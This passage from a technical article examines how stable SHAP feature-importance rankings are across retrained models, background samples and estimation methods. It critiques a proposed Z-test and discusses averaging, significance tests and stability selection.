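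Other model classes share credit differently. LASSO tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest, which makes the ratio infinite. A random forest trains its trees independently, so the ratio should approach 1 as the number of trees grows. The two features can still swap order with each retraining, but the swap matters less because their SHAP values are nearly the same.

### How common unstable rankings are

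To see how often feature rankings change on real data, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if, for any pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models ranked the two in the less common order. Fifty-two datasets, or 68%, were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

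They consider 68% a conservative figure because 20 models are too few to catch every unstable pair. A pair with a true flip rate of 10%, for example, has only a 32% chance of crossing their threshold. But a pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing it, and the survey counts a dataset if even one pair crosses. With 30 independent pairs of this kind, at least one would cross about 90% of the time. The survey may therefore overstate the problem for datasets with many features. It also counts swaps near the bottom of the ranking, which a consistency check of the top features would ignore.

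Features tend to swap ranks when they are both correlated and similar in importance, so developers should look for pairs that meet both conditions. In a well-known breast cancer dataset, two measures of cell nucleus size ("worst perimeter" and "worst area") have a correlation of 0.98 and a flip rate of 48%, close to the maximum of 50%. Two other features with a correlation of 0.82 flipped only 2% of the time because one was clearly more important. In data on 32,581 loans, the borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86 but kept the same order because age contributed about three times as much.

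### The flip rate and the Z-test

The flip rate depends on how large the gap between two features is compared with how much it varies. Let $D$ be the difference between their aggregate SHAP values in one retrained model. Over many retrainings, $D$ has an average $\Delta$ (the gap) and a standard deviation $\sigma$ (the spread). If $D$ is roughly normally distributed, the chance that a single model reverses the average order is

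$$\text{flip rate} = \Phi\left(-\frac{|\Delta|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose that income leads debt by 0.02 on average, with a spread of 0.05. The flip rate is $\Phi(-0.4)$, or 34%. The chance that two newly trained models disagree with each other is higher, at 2 × 0.34 × 0.66, or about 45%.

Caraker and colleagues also propose a paired Z-test, which asks whether the average gap over $M$ models could be due to chance. It is paired because each difference comes from two features in the same model:

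$$Z = \frac{|\bar{D}|}{s/\sqrt{M}}$$

Here $\bar{D}$ is the measured average gap and $s$ is the measured spread. With 25 models, the income example gives Z = 0.02/(0.05/5) = 2.0, just above the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Caraker and colleagues conclude that above this threshold the flip rate is at most about 2.5%, so the ranking is stable. But in this example the flip rate is 34%.

The error comes from treating a reliable average as if it made each model reliable. By their own formula, the gap divided by the spread is $Z/\sqrt{M}$, so the same Z means a higher flip rate when it comes from more models:

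| Number of models | Flip rate at Z = 1.96 | Z needed for a flip rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19% | 3.7 |
| 25 | 35% | 8.2 |
| 100 | 42% | 16.4 |

Training more models makes a small gap easier to detect without making it larger. The 2.5% figure is correct for averages. If the true gap equals the measured one, a new average over 25 models would reverse the order 2.5% of the time. Developers who plan to report an averaged ranking can use Z. The gap divided by the spread is the better guide to whether one model's ranking would survive retraining. With only five models, 1.96 is too low a threshold even for the average, because the spread is uncertain. The usual small-sample correction raises it to 2.78.

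Caraker and colleagues tested the flip-rate formula against 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets. When the gap was between half the spread and the full spread, the predicted and observed rates were both 23%. For smaller gaps, the formula predicted 40% on average, but the observed rate was 18%. A Z of 1.96 over 25 models falls in this lower range, so 35% may be too high for a typical pair. Even 18% is about seven times the rate they claim.

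### Stability does not follow from accuracy

Developers still need the consistency check after choosing the most accurate model, because accurate models can have unstable feature rankings. Gan and colleagues tested 14 measures of feature importance, including Shapley values, on 13 classification and 13 regression datasets, retraining on 100 random splits of the data. The importance rankings were often unstable, and less stable than the predictions. On one genetic dataset, one method had an average overlap above 0.9 while all the others were below 0.3. No method was the most stable on every dataset.

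They tested for a link between accuracy and stability in two ways. Within a dataset, more accurate methods were not generally more stable. There were two significant exceptions, and in one of them neural networks had done poorly on both accuracy and stability. Across datasets, no method's rankings were significantly more stable where it was more accurate. Each comparison used only around a dozen points, so a moderate link could have gone undetected, but even that would be too weak for accuracy to replace measuring stability directly.

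The freight study seems to point the other way, since its two most accurate models, both tree ensembles, also had the most stable top features. Balfaqih and Arief found an average top-five similarity of 0.80 for gradient boosting but only 0.38 for the basic neural network. A score of 0.80 would result if 40% of the pairs had identical top fives and the other 60% differed by one feature. But logistic regression had the most stable ranking over all 47 features, with a Spearman correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for the ensembles, whose unimportant features kept changing places. One dataset with six models cannot establish a general link between accuracy and stability, and even in this study, which model is most stable depends on the measure used.

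Random variation in training explains little of the disagreement between different kinds of model, because Balfaqih and Arief averaged each model's SHAP values over the 20 splits before comparing them. Logistic regression and the two smaller neural networks relied heavily on the destination country and the type of product, while the largest network and the tree ensembles relied more on quantity, price, weight and value.

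Balfaqih and Arief's test, which replaced features with their averages, suggests that each ranking identified features its own model used, and that the rankings differed because the models used different features. Replacing the top five SHAP features changed 22.5% of the predicted classes, compared with 5.2% for five random features. Even in the model that reacted least, replacing the top five moved predicted probabilities by 14.0 percentage points, about twice as much as replacing random features did in any model.

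### Which ranks survive retraining

Stability also differs between parts of the same ranking. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 XGBoost models on 30,000 credit card accounts from Taiwan, changing only the random seed. The models were almost equally accurate, with an AUC between 0.774 and 0.781. The table shows where six of the 79 features ranked, including the five with the best average rank:

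| Feature | Range of ranks | Models with it in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 1–2 | 100 |
| Payment two months late in September | 1–3 | 100 |
| September bill | 3–5 | 100 |
| September payment | 3–7 | 95 |
| August payment | 4–9 | 51 |
| Use of revolving credit in August | 15–61 | 0 |

The first three features are safe choices for a top-five list, but the fifth feature was in the top five only about half the time. Two of these models could easily have a top-five similarity of 0.67 just because their seeds differ. In the middle of the ranking, the August revolving-credit feature had 25 different ranks.

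Lin and Wang summarise the agreement with Kendall's W, which compares many rankings at once and runs from 0 to 1. Their value of 0.98 does not reflect any of these changes in rank. Some of the agreement comes from columns that could hardly matter to any model. For example, only two customers were eight months late in April, and the column that records this came last in all 100 models.

Feature rankings tend to vary more across retrained neural networks than across retrained XGBoost models. On the breast cancer data, Caraker and colleagues found that 87% of feature pairs were unstable across 20 retrained networks, compared with 37% for XGBoost. When they repeated the SHAP calculation on a single network, only 11% were unstable, so most of the variation came from training. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* also reports that molecule rankings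 changed with the network's architecture and random starting weights.

### When settings matter more than chance

Even a model with no randomness in training can give different explanations if developers change its settings. *EvoXplain* trained logistic regression on the breast cancer data 1,000 times for each of ten splits, varying the regularisation strength, which controls how strongly training pushes coefficients towards zero. Average accuracy was about 96% to 98%, but in every split the SHAP values fell into two groups. When the regularisation strength was fixed, there was only one group, as expected when training always gives the same result for the same data and settings.

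Collinearity cannot be the only cause, because the explanations also split into groups on simulated data with uncorrelated features. But the evidence that the models reason in two distinct ways is weaker than it looks. EvoXplain subtracts the average explanation from each one and rescales the differences to the same length before it forms groups. If the explanations vary smoothly along a straight line, this creates two groups by moving them all to two opposite points. The actual explanations lay along a smooth curve, so it is safer to conclude that they changed gradually with the settings.

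The changes still affected predictions for individual patients. In one split, two models chosen to represent the two groups gave probabilities of cancer that differed by more than 30 percentage points on 15 test cases. For one tumour, one model predicted a 72% probability and the other predicted 4%.

### Averaging SHAP values over many models

If each model's ranking is partly an accident, averaging over many models should cancel much of the accident. Caraker and colleagues call their version of this DASH, for Diversified Aggregation of SHAP. In its simplest form, developers train $M$ models with different seeds and average each feature's aggregate SHAP value:

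$$\bar{\varphi}_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\varphi_j(f_i)$$

The full procedure trains 200 XGBoost models with random settings and limits each tree to at most half of the features, which forces different models to rely on different members of a correlated group. It discards models that predict noticeably worse than the best one, selects up to 30 of the rest that use the features as differently as possible, and averages their SHAP values.

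In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate within correlated groups from 18.7% to 3.7%. Resampling the data for the SHAP calculation with a single model did not help. On the breast cancer data, the full procedure raised the stability score from 0.38 for a single tuned model to 0.93, and Caraker and colleagues report that averaging over seeds scored only 0.06 lower. The two methods did equally well on their simulated linear data, so most developers can start with seed averaging, which is simpler.

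The number of models required depends on the pair of features. For an averaged ranking to have a flip rate of 5% or less,

$$M \ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

In the income example, 17 models are enough. For worst perimeter and worst area, where the gap is about 0.15 times the spread, the formula gives 120. Caraker and colleagues report that the order of this pair still flipped 30% of the time in averages of 25 models and never in averages of 50. But they had trained only 50 models in total, so unless they drew some models more than once, every average of 50 was identical and no flip was possible.

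The first drawback of averaging is that interchangeable features end up tied. Their true averages are equal, so training more models cannot rank them. But the computed averages are almost never equal, so software that sorts them will still print an order. Developers have to decide which differences are too uncertain to report, for example with the Z-test, and list those features as a group. A Z below the threshold can also mean that they trained too few models to detect a real difference.

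The second drawback of averaging is that the average may not describe the deployed model. If half of the retrained models rely on income and half on debt, the average gives both features equal credit, although no model uses them equally. In EvoXplain's results, the average explanation lay in a region with few actual models. If the deployed model relies on income alone and the income data later become unreliable, the averaged ranking would understate the damage.

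In a simulation of loan refusals by Caraker and colleagues, 43% of 6,602 refused applicants had a different main reason for refusal depending on which of 25 models was used. Averaging the explanations across models gave every applicant a stable main reason. But if a lender uses only one of those models, that reason may not be the one that led to the refusal. For questions about a particular model, they recommend reporting its own SHAP values with a warning about their instability.

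Developers can avoid the second drawback by deploying the average of the models' predictions. Because SHAP values are linear in the model, the SHAP values of the averaged prediction are exactly the average of the models' SHAP values, as long as all are computed with the same background sample. As with groups of correlated features, developers need to combine the signed values for each case before taking absolute values. The explanation then accurately describes the deployed system, but every decision requires running many models.

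In *Bootstrapping-Based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Matijevic and Yau (2026) object that such a combination is harder to interpret because its members use the predictors in different ways. They instead train a single neural network with a penalty for differing from the predictions of models trained on resampled data. On records of heart attack patients, this reduced the average distance between the network's predictions and the resampled models' median prediction from 0.059 to 0.019, with little change in AUC. The new network's SHAP values had a correlation of 0.89 with those of an ordinary one, so the penalty did not greatly change which features mattered. This comparison doesn't test whether retraining the network on new data would change the ranking.

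## How the SHAP calculation itself changes the ranking

Two runs of SHAP on the same trained model can rank its features differently, because software usually estimates SHAP values instead of calculating them exactly. An exact calculation needs the model's average prediction for every combination of known features, and each extra feature doubles the number of combinations. The 47 features in the freight study have about 140 trillion combinations. Chen and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast for every kind of model as the number of features grows.

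Estimating SHAP values saves computation in two ways, and both add noise. The software averages over a background sample of perhaps 100 rows instead of all the training data, so a different draw of rows gives different averages. It also uses only some combinations of features, usually chosen at random. Kernel SHAP, the most popular method that works for any model, fits a weighted linear regression to the average predictions for the sampled combinations and uses the coefficients as SHAP values.

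### Which models allow an exact calculation

For some models, developers can avoid sampling combinations altogether:

| Model | Method | Samples combinations? | Exact for a given background sample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Coefficient times distance from the background mean | No | Yes |
| Trees, including forests and boosted trees | Interventional TreeSHAP | No | Yes |
| Trees | Path-dependent TreeSHAP | No | No, it approximates conditional SHAP without a background sample |
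| Neural network | DeepSHAP | No | No |
| Any model with about ten features or fewer | Kernel SHAP with every combination | No | Yes |
| Any model with more features | Kernel SHAP with sampled combinations | Yes | No, only close on average |

TreeSHAP is fast because it can calculate each leaf's contribution separately, using only the features on the path to that leaf, and then add up the contributions. DeepSHAP gives the same answer every time for the same background sample, but that answer is an approximation and may be inaccurate. Even the exact methods are exact only for the background rows that developers supply, so their results change when those rows change.

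More computation reduces the noise from sampling feature combinations, but not necessarily the noise from choosing a background sample. *RankingSHAP* (2024), which explains models that rank search results, reports that repeated runs with the same background sample agreed more closely as the number of sampled combinations rose. Raising the background sample from 5 rows to 100 had no visible effect on stability. The method draws pairs of one combination and one background row, so a larger background sample helps little unless the number of pairs grows too.

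### Separate seeds for the model and the explanation

Hwang and colleagues compared the noise in SHAP with the effect of retraining by using two random seeds. One seed controlled how they trained and selected the model, and the other controlled which 100 background rows they drew. They changed one seed while holding the other fixed, did five runs of each kind, and compared all ten pairs of runs for every test case. They did this for five kinds of model on four datasets:

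| Dataset | Rows | Features | Usually the larger source of disagreement | Pairs of SHAP runs with different top threes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | Retraining | 30% |
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | Retraining | 28% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | SHAP | 49% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | SHAP | 24% |

The last column is for one fixed model, an FT-Transformer (a neural network designed for tables), which had the highest figures. The pattern makes sense because models trained on a few hundred rows can differ a lot, while models trained on tens of thousands should be more alike. The background sample is 100 rows in both cases, and redrawing it changed the top three about as often on the two small datasets as on ACS Income. This suggests that the datasets differ mainly in how much retraining matters. Four datasets are too few to prove that size is the reason, and some models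 on the smaller datasets did not fit the pattern.

The second seed does not control which combinations Kernel SHAP samples, so noise from the background rows could be mixed with noise from the sampled combinations. But three of the datasets have few enough features for the method to try every combination. Only German Credit, with 65,536 combinations and a limit of 1,024, needed sampling. When Hwang and colleagues used all the training rows as background, disagreement between runs on Diabetes fell to about zero. On German Credit, two runs on a neural network still had different top three features about 9% to 13% of the time. The sampled combinations are the likely cause, since the background no longer varied.

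To judge how much disagreement is a lot, Hwang and colleagues used two random baselines. The Mallows model starts from one ranking and shuffles it slightly. A shuffled ranking with $m$ pairs of features out of order has a probability proportional to

$$q^{\,m}$$

With $q$ = 0.4, a swap of two neighbours is 0.4 times as likely as no change. Pairs of shuffled rankings were simulated with $q$ from 0.3 to 0.5, and the smallest average distance was used as a threshold. The Dirichlet model serves the same purpose for the SHAP values themselves. It randomly divides a fixed total of 0.4 among the features twice and gives a typical distance between the two results.

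Neither baseline is very demanding or informative here. For the top three features on German Credit, the Mallows threshold is a Jaccard distance (1 minus the similarity) of 0.298. Replacing a single feature gives a distance of 0.5, so any change exceeds the threshold, and the percentages in the table only show how often the top three changed. The Dirichlet threshold has the opposite problem. For Give Me Some Credit, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.125, while SHAP values from a random background sample were typically only 0.006 to 0.010 away from those using the full training data. Almost no pair of runs exceeded the threshold, even where the top features kept changing.

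The top-ranked feature also varied between runs. For each applicant in Give Me Some Credit, Hwang and colleagues identified the feature with the largest average SHAP value over five runs, ignoring signs. With the FT-Transformer, that feature came first in only 70.2% of runs, and two runs had different leading features 42.9% of the time. On German Credit and Diabetes, the leading feature came first in about 96% to 97% of runs. Increasing the background sample from 100 rows to 1,600 reduced the share of pairs of runs with different top threes on Give Me Some Credit from 49% to 19%.

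Confident predictions did not always have stable explanations. The German Credit applicant whose two explanations shared no top-three features had a predicted 94% risk of being a bad borrower. That applicant was an extreme case, though, with no feature that reached the top three in at least four of five runs. The median applicant in the dataset had three such features.

### What averaging over cases removes

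All these results are about explanations of single cases. Noise should affect the aggregate SHAP values in a consistency check less, but how much less depends on where the noise comes from.

If the software draws new combinations for each case, the errors are largely independent, and the random error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. A small bias remains because developers average absolute values. If a feature's true SHAP value is zero for every case but the estimates vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, its aggregate SHAP value will be about 0.008, however many cases the developers explain. This bias can reorder the features at the bottom of a ranking but matters little at the top.

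An unrepresentative background sample is a bigger problem, because every case shares it. Take an invented linear model that adds 0.2 to the predicted risk of applicants with a past bankruptcy, who make up 5% of the total. If a share $m$ of the background rows has a bankruptcy, the SHAP value is $0.2(1-m)$ for applicants with one and $-0.2m$ for everyone else. The aggregate is

$$0.05 \times 0.2(1-m) + 0.95 \times 0.2m = 0.2(0.05 + 0.9m)$$

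The correct aggregate is 0.019. A background sample of 100 rows has three or fewer bankruptcies about a quarter of the time, and seven or more about a quarter of the time. The aggregate is 0.015 with three bankruptcies and 0.023 with seven. Explaining a million applicants instead of a thousand would not correct this error, but a background sample of 1,000 rows would put the aggregate between 0.018 and 0.020 about half the time.

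The same problem occurs with real data. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, trained a neural network to predict deaths in intensive care from 21 measurements. They ranked the measurements by total absolute SHAP value over 13,476 admissions, which gives the same order as the average, and repeated this with 100 different background samples of each size tested. With 100-row samples, the average Jaccard similarity for the top quarter of the ranking was 0.90, about what would result if three in ten pairs of rankings differed by one feature in that quarter. With 1,000 rows, it was 0.94. The exact order was less stable at both sizes.

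Yuan and colleagues conclude that SHAP ranks the most and least important features more reliably than those in between, since similarity was lowest in the two middle quarters of the ranking. Part of that pattern would appear even if SHAP ranked all features equally reliably, because a feature in a middle quarter can move out in either direction, while one in the top quarter can only move down. Yuan and colleagues also tested only one network on one dataset, and DeepSHAP's approximation may behave differently from an exact method.

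### Repeatable but different from the full background

Summarising the training data instead of sampling from it can make the calculation more repeatable. K-means clustering groups similar rows and replaces each group with its centre, weighted by the size of the group. Chen and colleagues suggest this kind of clustering when the background has to be small, because it covers the data better than a few random rows.

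Hwang and colleagues found that SHAP runs agreed much more closely when the background data came from K-means. They then compared the results with a reference calculation that used all the training rows as background. On Give Me Some Credit, the SHAP values from K-means were about three to eight times as far from the reference as those from random rows. With K-means, 78% to 90% of the explanations had a different top three features from the reference, depending on the model. For the decision tree, 89% differed with K-means and 6% with random rows. The decision tree is the best comparison because some of the neural networks gave slightly different predictions in the reference calculation, so the choice of background may not explain their whole gap.

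Suppose, for example, that a model adds 0.4 to the risk of borrowers with three or more missed payments. In one group of similar borrowers, 90% have missed none and 10% have missed five. The group's centre is 0.5 missed payments, which the SHAP library rounds to zero, the nearest value in the data, so the background no longer includes the borrowers with five missed payments. If this group were the whole dataset, the feature's aggregate SHAP value would fall from 0.072 to 0.040 in every run.

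Hwang and colleagues prefer to call this a different target rather than an error, since a different background defines different SHAP values. Either way, high agreement between repeated runs doesn't show that the ranking describes how the model behaves on the actual population. Developers who use K-means should compare at least one model's ranking with the ranking from a large random background sample.

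### Testing whether a top-k ranking is settled

Repeating a SHAP calculation shows that the ranking varies, but not how many more samples are needed. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) offers two tests for determining this number. Both require an estimate of each feature's importance and of the random error in that estimate.

The first test finds how many places at the top of the ranking are settled. It compares the leading feature with every other feature. If the lead is too large to be due to chance in every comparison, first place is settled, and the test then compares the second feature with every feature below it. It stops at the first failure. If it stops after three successes, only the order of the top three is settled.

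The second test is for developers who care only about which features are in the top k. They choose k beforehand, and the test compares each feature in the top k with each feature outside it. It ignores the order within the top k, so it can succeed when the first test fails.

Both tests allow for the fact that the leading feature may lead partly by luck. They calculate how likely such a large lead would be among results in which that feature had come first anyway. When the runner-up is the closest rival, the calculation reduces to a familiar one. With $n$ samples for each feature, the order is settled at error rate $\alpha$ if

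$$\frac{\hat\phi_1 - \hat\phi_2}{\sqrt{(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/n}} > z_{1-\alpha/2}$$

where $\hat\phi_1$ and $\hat\phi_2$ are the two estimates, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of single samples, and $z_{1-\alpha/2}$ is 1.645 for an error rate of 10%. If the gap is 0.02 and both standard deviations are 0.1, about 136 samples per feature are enough. If the gap is 0.005, it takes about 2,165, because a gap a quarter as large needs 16 times as many samples.

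Goldwasser and Hooker tried the tests on neural networks trained on five datasets, with 30 cases from each and 50 repetitions per case. The error rate never exceeded the chosen limit. Their tests tended to confirm more positions in the ranking than Neuhof and Benjamini's method, but still confirmed few. On German Credit, the median number of confirmed positions was one, or two when the error limit was 20%. With a 5% limit, the test failed to confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the applicants.

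It is tempting to keep sampling until a test succeeds, but this produces too many false successes, since each new attempt is another chance to be lucky. Goldwasser and Hooker propose two ways around this:

- **SPRT-SHAP** uses a test that remains valid however often developers look at the results. The price is a higher standard of evidence, and on most of the datasets it could not settle the order of the top five within its budget for every case.
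- **StableSHAP** discards the samples for two features whenever it cannot separate them, and draws a new and usually larger set. It spends most of its effort on close contests near the top. In one example, the clear leader needed only the initial 100 samples.

The tests also work for aggregate importance scores, although these experiments used only single cases. The tests assume that each estimate is right on average, which is not quite true when developers take absolute values of noisy SHAP values. They also cannot detect an error that all the samples share. If every calculation uses the same 100 background rows, a test may confirm a ranking that would change with another 100. Simply repeating the calculation has the same limitation. Conti and colleagues found that SHAP gave practically identical values in 50 runs on two of their four datasets, but they kept the background fixed, so this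 result does not show how the values would change with a new background sample.

### A feature that the model uses but SHAP scores at zero

Even an exact SHAP value can be misleading, so better estimation cannot solve every problem. For example, Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a function of two features, with data lying on a ring, where one feature matters but has a SHAP value of zero for every case.

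A smaller version shows how this works. Each feature can be low, middle or high, and only the four combinations in bold occur in the data, equally often. The numbers are the model's predictions:

| | Second feature low | Second feature middle | Second feature high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First feature low** | 3 | **−1** | 3 |
| **First feature middle** | **0** | 0 | **0** |
| **First feature high** | −3 | **1** | −3 |

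When the second feature is in the middle, the prediction is −1 or 1 depending entirely on the first feature. Now take the case with a prediction of 1. The average prediction is 0. If SHAP reveals the first feature before the second, it fills in the second from the data, which is low a quarter of the time, middle half the time and high a quarter of the time:

$$\tfrac{1}{4}(-3) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{4}(-3) = -1$$

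If SHAP reveals the first feature before the second, the first appears to lower the prediction by 1. If SHAP reveals it after the second, it raises the prediction from 0 to 1. These effects average to zero. The same happens in the other cases, so the first feature has an aggregate SHAP value of zero and all the attribution goes to the second. The predictions of −3 and 3 cause this, although they are for feature combinations that never occur.

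The remedy is to shuffle each column separately before running SHAP, and to use the shuffled rows as both the cases to explain and the background. All nine combinations of feature values then occur. In this example, the first feature's aggregate SHAP value rises from 0 to 0.5, equal to the second feature's. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if a feature's exact SHAP value is zero for every combination that shuffling can produce, the model does not depend on that feature for any of those combinations.

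For values that are small but not zero, their guarantee is much weaker. If the model's predictions lie between 0 and 1 and a feature's aggregate SHAP value on the shuffled data is at most $\varepsilon$, some function that ignores the feature matches the model with a mean squared error below

$$d^2\varepsilon$$

With 10 features and an aggregate of 0.001, the limit on the squared error is 0.1, which still allows typical errors of about 0.3. With 47 features and the same aggregate, the limit is 2.2, which guarantees nothing because the squared error cannot exceed 1. The limit also applies to an average over the shuffled rows, many of which may be unrealistic. For Kernel SHAP, the limit has an additional term for sampling error.

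Bhattacharjee and colleagues found their example with an optimisation program, so it is not evidence that ordinary training often produces such models. They also say there are better methods for choosing which features to discard. Shuffling is most useful for rechecking features near the bottom of the ranking, such as when developers want to claim that none of their models uses an applicant's sex. It is a poor substitute for the main ranking because it gives weight to inputs the model will never receive.

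### Settings to hold fixed

Besides the cases and the background sample, developers need to keep several less obvious settings the same for every model configuration. According to the SHAP library's documentation, its tree explainer uses interventional SHAP by default if developers supply a background sample, and the path-dependent method if they don't. Leaving out the background sample for one configuration therefore also changes the kind of SHAP value. The default also changed in version 0.47.

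The output that SHAP explains can also differ between models. By default, it is log-odds for an XGBoost classifier and probability for a scikit-learn random forest. Features can rank differently on the two scales. In log-odds, a feature that moves the prediction from −6 to −4 has twice the effect of one that moves it from 0 to 1. In probabilities, the second feature has the larger effect, because it moves the prediction from 50% to 73%, while the first moves it from 0.2% to 1.8%.

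| Setting | What to do |
|---|---|
| Kind of SHAP | Choose interventional or conditional explicitly for every configuration |
| Model output | Explain probabilities everywhere, or log-odds everywhere |
| Background sample | Use the same rows, and for a feature subset delete only the missing columns |
| Cases to explain | Use the same held-out rows |
| Estimation method | Use an exact method where there is one, and otherwise the same number of combinations |
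| Categorical features | Explain the original column, not the separate yes-or-no columns made from it |
| Limits on the number of features | Turn off options that force most SHAP values to zero |
| Software | Use the same library version and the same rule for ties |

The advice on categorical features comes from Hwang and colleagues. If SHAP treats each category as a separate column, it can create an applicant who lives in two regions at once, and it splits the credit for region into several small parts. In their test on heart data with 278 features, they used an option that kept only ten features in each explanation, and two runs often kept different ones.

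The SHAP documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random background rows, and the results of Yuan and colleagues support using the upper end. Computing time can make this impractical, because it grows in proportion to the number of background rows. One run of Kernel SHAP on 9,000 test cases, with 100 background rows and 1,024 feature combinations, took Hwang and colleagues about 24 hours on one graphics processor. The exact method is usually much faster for boosted trees and random forests.

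Sharing a background sample makes the comparison fair, but it can make the models look more alike than they are. In the bankruptcy example, a sample with too many bankruptcies would push bankruptcy up the ranking in every model that uses it. Developers should repeat the comparison with at least one new background sample. They can also compare each model's rankings across the two samples. If changing the background gives a single model a top-five similarity of only 0.67 with itself, a similarity of 0.67 between two models explained with different backgrounds is no evidence that the models differ.

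## When agreement is evidence that a model is sound, and when it misleads

Agreement between SHAP rankings is evidence that a model is sound only if a sound model is more likely to produce it than a flawed one. A sound model here is one that relies on inputs that will be available and mean the same thing after deployment. How likely a flawed model is to produce agreement depends on the flaw.

Bayes' rule shows how much agreement should change a developer's confidence:

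$$\frac{P(\text{sound} \mid \text{agreement})}{P(\text{flawed} \mid \text{agreement})} = \frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{flawed})} \times \frac{P(\text{agreement} \mid \text{sound})}{P(\text{agreement} \mid \text{flawed})}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer is 80% confident that a model is sound, which is odds of 4 to 1. SHAP rankings agree 90% of the time if the model is sound and 20% of the time if it has fitted noise. Agreement then multiplies the odds by 4.5, to 18 to 1, and raises confidence to about 95%. Now suppose the possible flaw is leakage. Almost every version of a model with leakage will rely on the leaked column, so the rankings agree 95% of the time. That is more often than the 90% for a sound model, so agreement lowers confidence slightly, to 79%.

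| Possible flaw | Chance of agreement if flawed | Confidence after agreement | Confidence after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to noise | 20% | 95% | 33% |
| Leakage | 95% | 79% | 89% |

If leakage is the only worry, disagreement is actually reassuring, because a leaked column would usually have made the rankings agree.

Most developers have to worry about both noise and leakage. If each starts with a 10% chance, agreement raises the probability that the model is sound from 80% to 86%. The chance of noise falls to 2%, but the chance of leakage rises to 11%. So once the explanations agree, it makes more sense to investigate leakage than to train another ten versions of the model.

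Further agreement does not always add evidence. Two independent passes would raise confidence to 99% if noise were the only possible flaw. But if the second comparison changes only a random seed that hardly affects the model, the rankings will agree whether or not the model is sound, and confidence should stay at 95%. Philosophers of science discuss this problem as part of robustness analysis, which asks whether a result holds up when scientists obtain it in different ways. In *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, Schupbach argues that statistical independence does not capture the kind of difference that matters. He favours an account in which a new method adds support if it can rule out an explanation that earlier methods left open. The value of such agreement as evidence remains contested, according to Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023) in *Robustness analysis*,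 but Schupbach's idea is useful for planning a consistency check. New seeds can rule out a lucky seed and new training samples can rule out a lucky sample, but neither can rule out leakage.

### The best case for the check

The check is most valuable when models are likely to fit noise, as they are with many features and few cases. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) showed this in *Stability Selection*, using 115 bacterial samples and 4,088 gene measurements. They shuffled all but six of the genes across the samples, which removed any real link between the shuffled genes and the outcome, vitamin production. LASSO, with the penalty that predicted best in cross-validation, selected 14 of the shuffled genes. When they ran LASSO repeatedly on random halves of the data, at least four of the six unshuffled genes stood out. With some added randomness in the penalty, all six ranked above every shuffled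 gene. The six were among the 200 genes most strongly associated with the outcome, so real applications may be harder.

Repeating the analysis separated real features from accidental ones here, which prediction alone did not do, because a gene that fits one half of the data by luck is unlikely to keep doing so. This is the best argument for the consistency check, and the reason Gan and colleagues call stability a prerequisite for reliability. Testing feature subsets can strengthen the evidence if developers predict beforehand how the explanation will change. For example, if they remove a kidney measure, a model fitted to noise would rarely shift its reliance to exactly the blood test used to calculate that measure.

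In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed treat consistent explanations as a strong surrogate for a robust model. They retrained image classifiers with a different random seed, training order or dropout rate (the share of a network switched off at random during training). They then trained a logistic regression to identify which of two models had produced an explanation. They scored consistency at 100% if the regression did no better than guessing and at 0% if it was always right. Neural networks averaged about 33%, compared with 94% for a support vector machine.

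These results do not show that the support vector machine was more robust. Its training involves little randomness, so retraining gives nearly the same model, including any faults. It was also less accurate on handwritten digits, at about 94% compared with 95% to 99% for the networks. The score measures how easy it is to tell two sets of explanations apart, so a small but systematic difference can bring it close to zero.

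### What stability selection guarantees

Meinshausen and Bühlmann turned the idea of repetition into a method with a mathematical guarantee:

1. Draw a random half of the rows and run a feature-selection method on it.
2. Repeat this many times (they consider 100 enough).
3. Keep the features that the method selected in at least a share $\pi$ of the runs.

If the method selects $q$ of $p$ candidate features on average, the expected number of irrelevant features that get through, $E(V)$, has an upper limit:

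$$E(V) \le \frac{q^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,p}$$

With 1,000 candidate features, 20 selected per run and $\pi$ = 0.9, the limit is 400 / (0.8 × 1,000) = 0.5. The final selection therefore includes at most 0.5 irrelevant features on average.

The guarantee requires $\pi$ to be above one half and the rows to be independent draws from the same population. The selection method must also do no worse than random guessing. The most demanding assumption is that the irrelevant features are exchangeable, which means that the method treats them all alike, apart from chance. Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that this assumption is stronger than they would like, although the limit held up well in their tests on real data.

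It is tempting to apply the formula to SHAP by treating the top five features as the selection, so that $q$ = 5. A developer could do this by retraining on random halves of the data, but with few features the guarantee is too weak to be useful:

| Number of features | Limit on false selections, top five, π = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.03 |
| 47 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 1.56 |
| 10 | 3.13 |

At most five features can pass in any row, so with ten features the guarantee allows most of those that pass to be irrelevant. *SeqMaestro* (2026), which applies a version of the method to models of genetic sequences, points out that with other settings the limit on irrelevant features can even exceed the number of candidates.

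Correlation is another obstacle. An irrelevant feature that is correlated with a relevant one will reach the top five more often than other irrelevant features, so the irrelevant features are not exchangeable. The proof also requires random halves of the data, so it doesn't cover most consistency checks, such as those that compare five seeds on the same rows, six kinds of model or a set of feature subsets.

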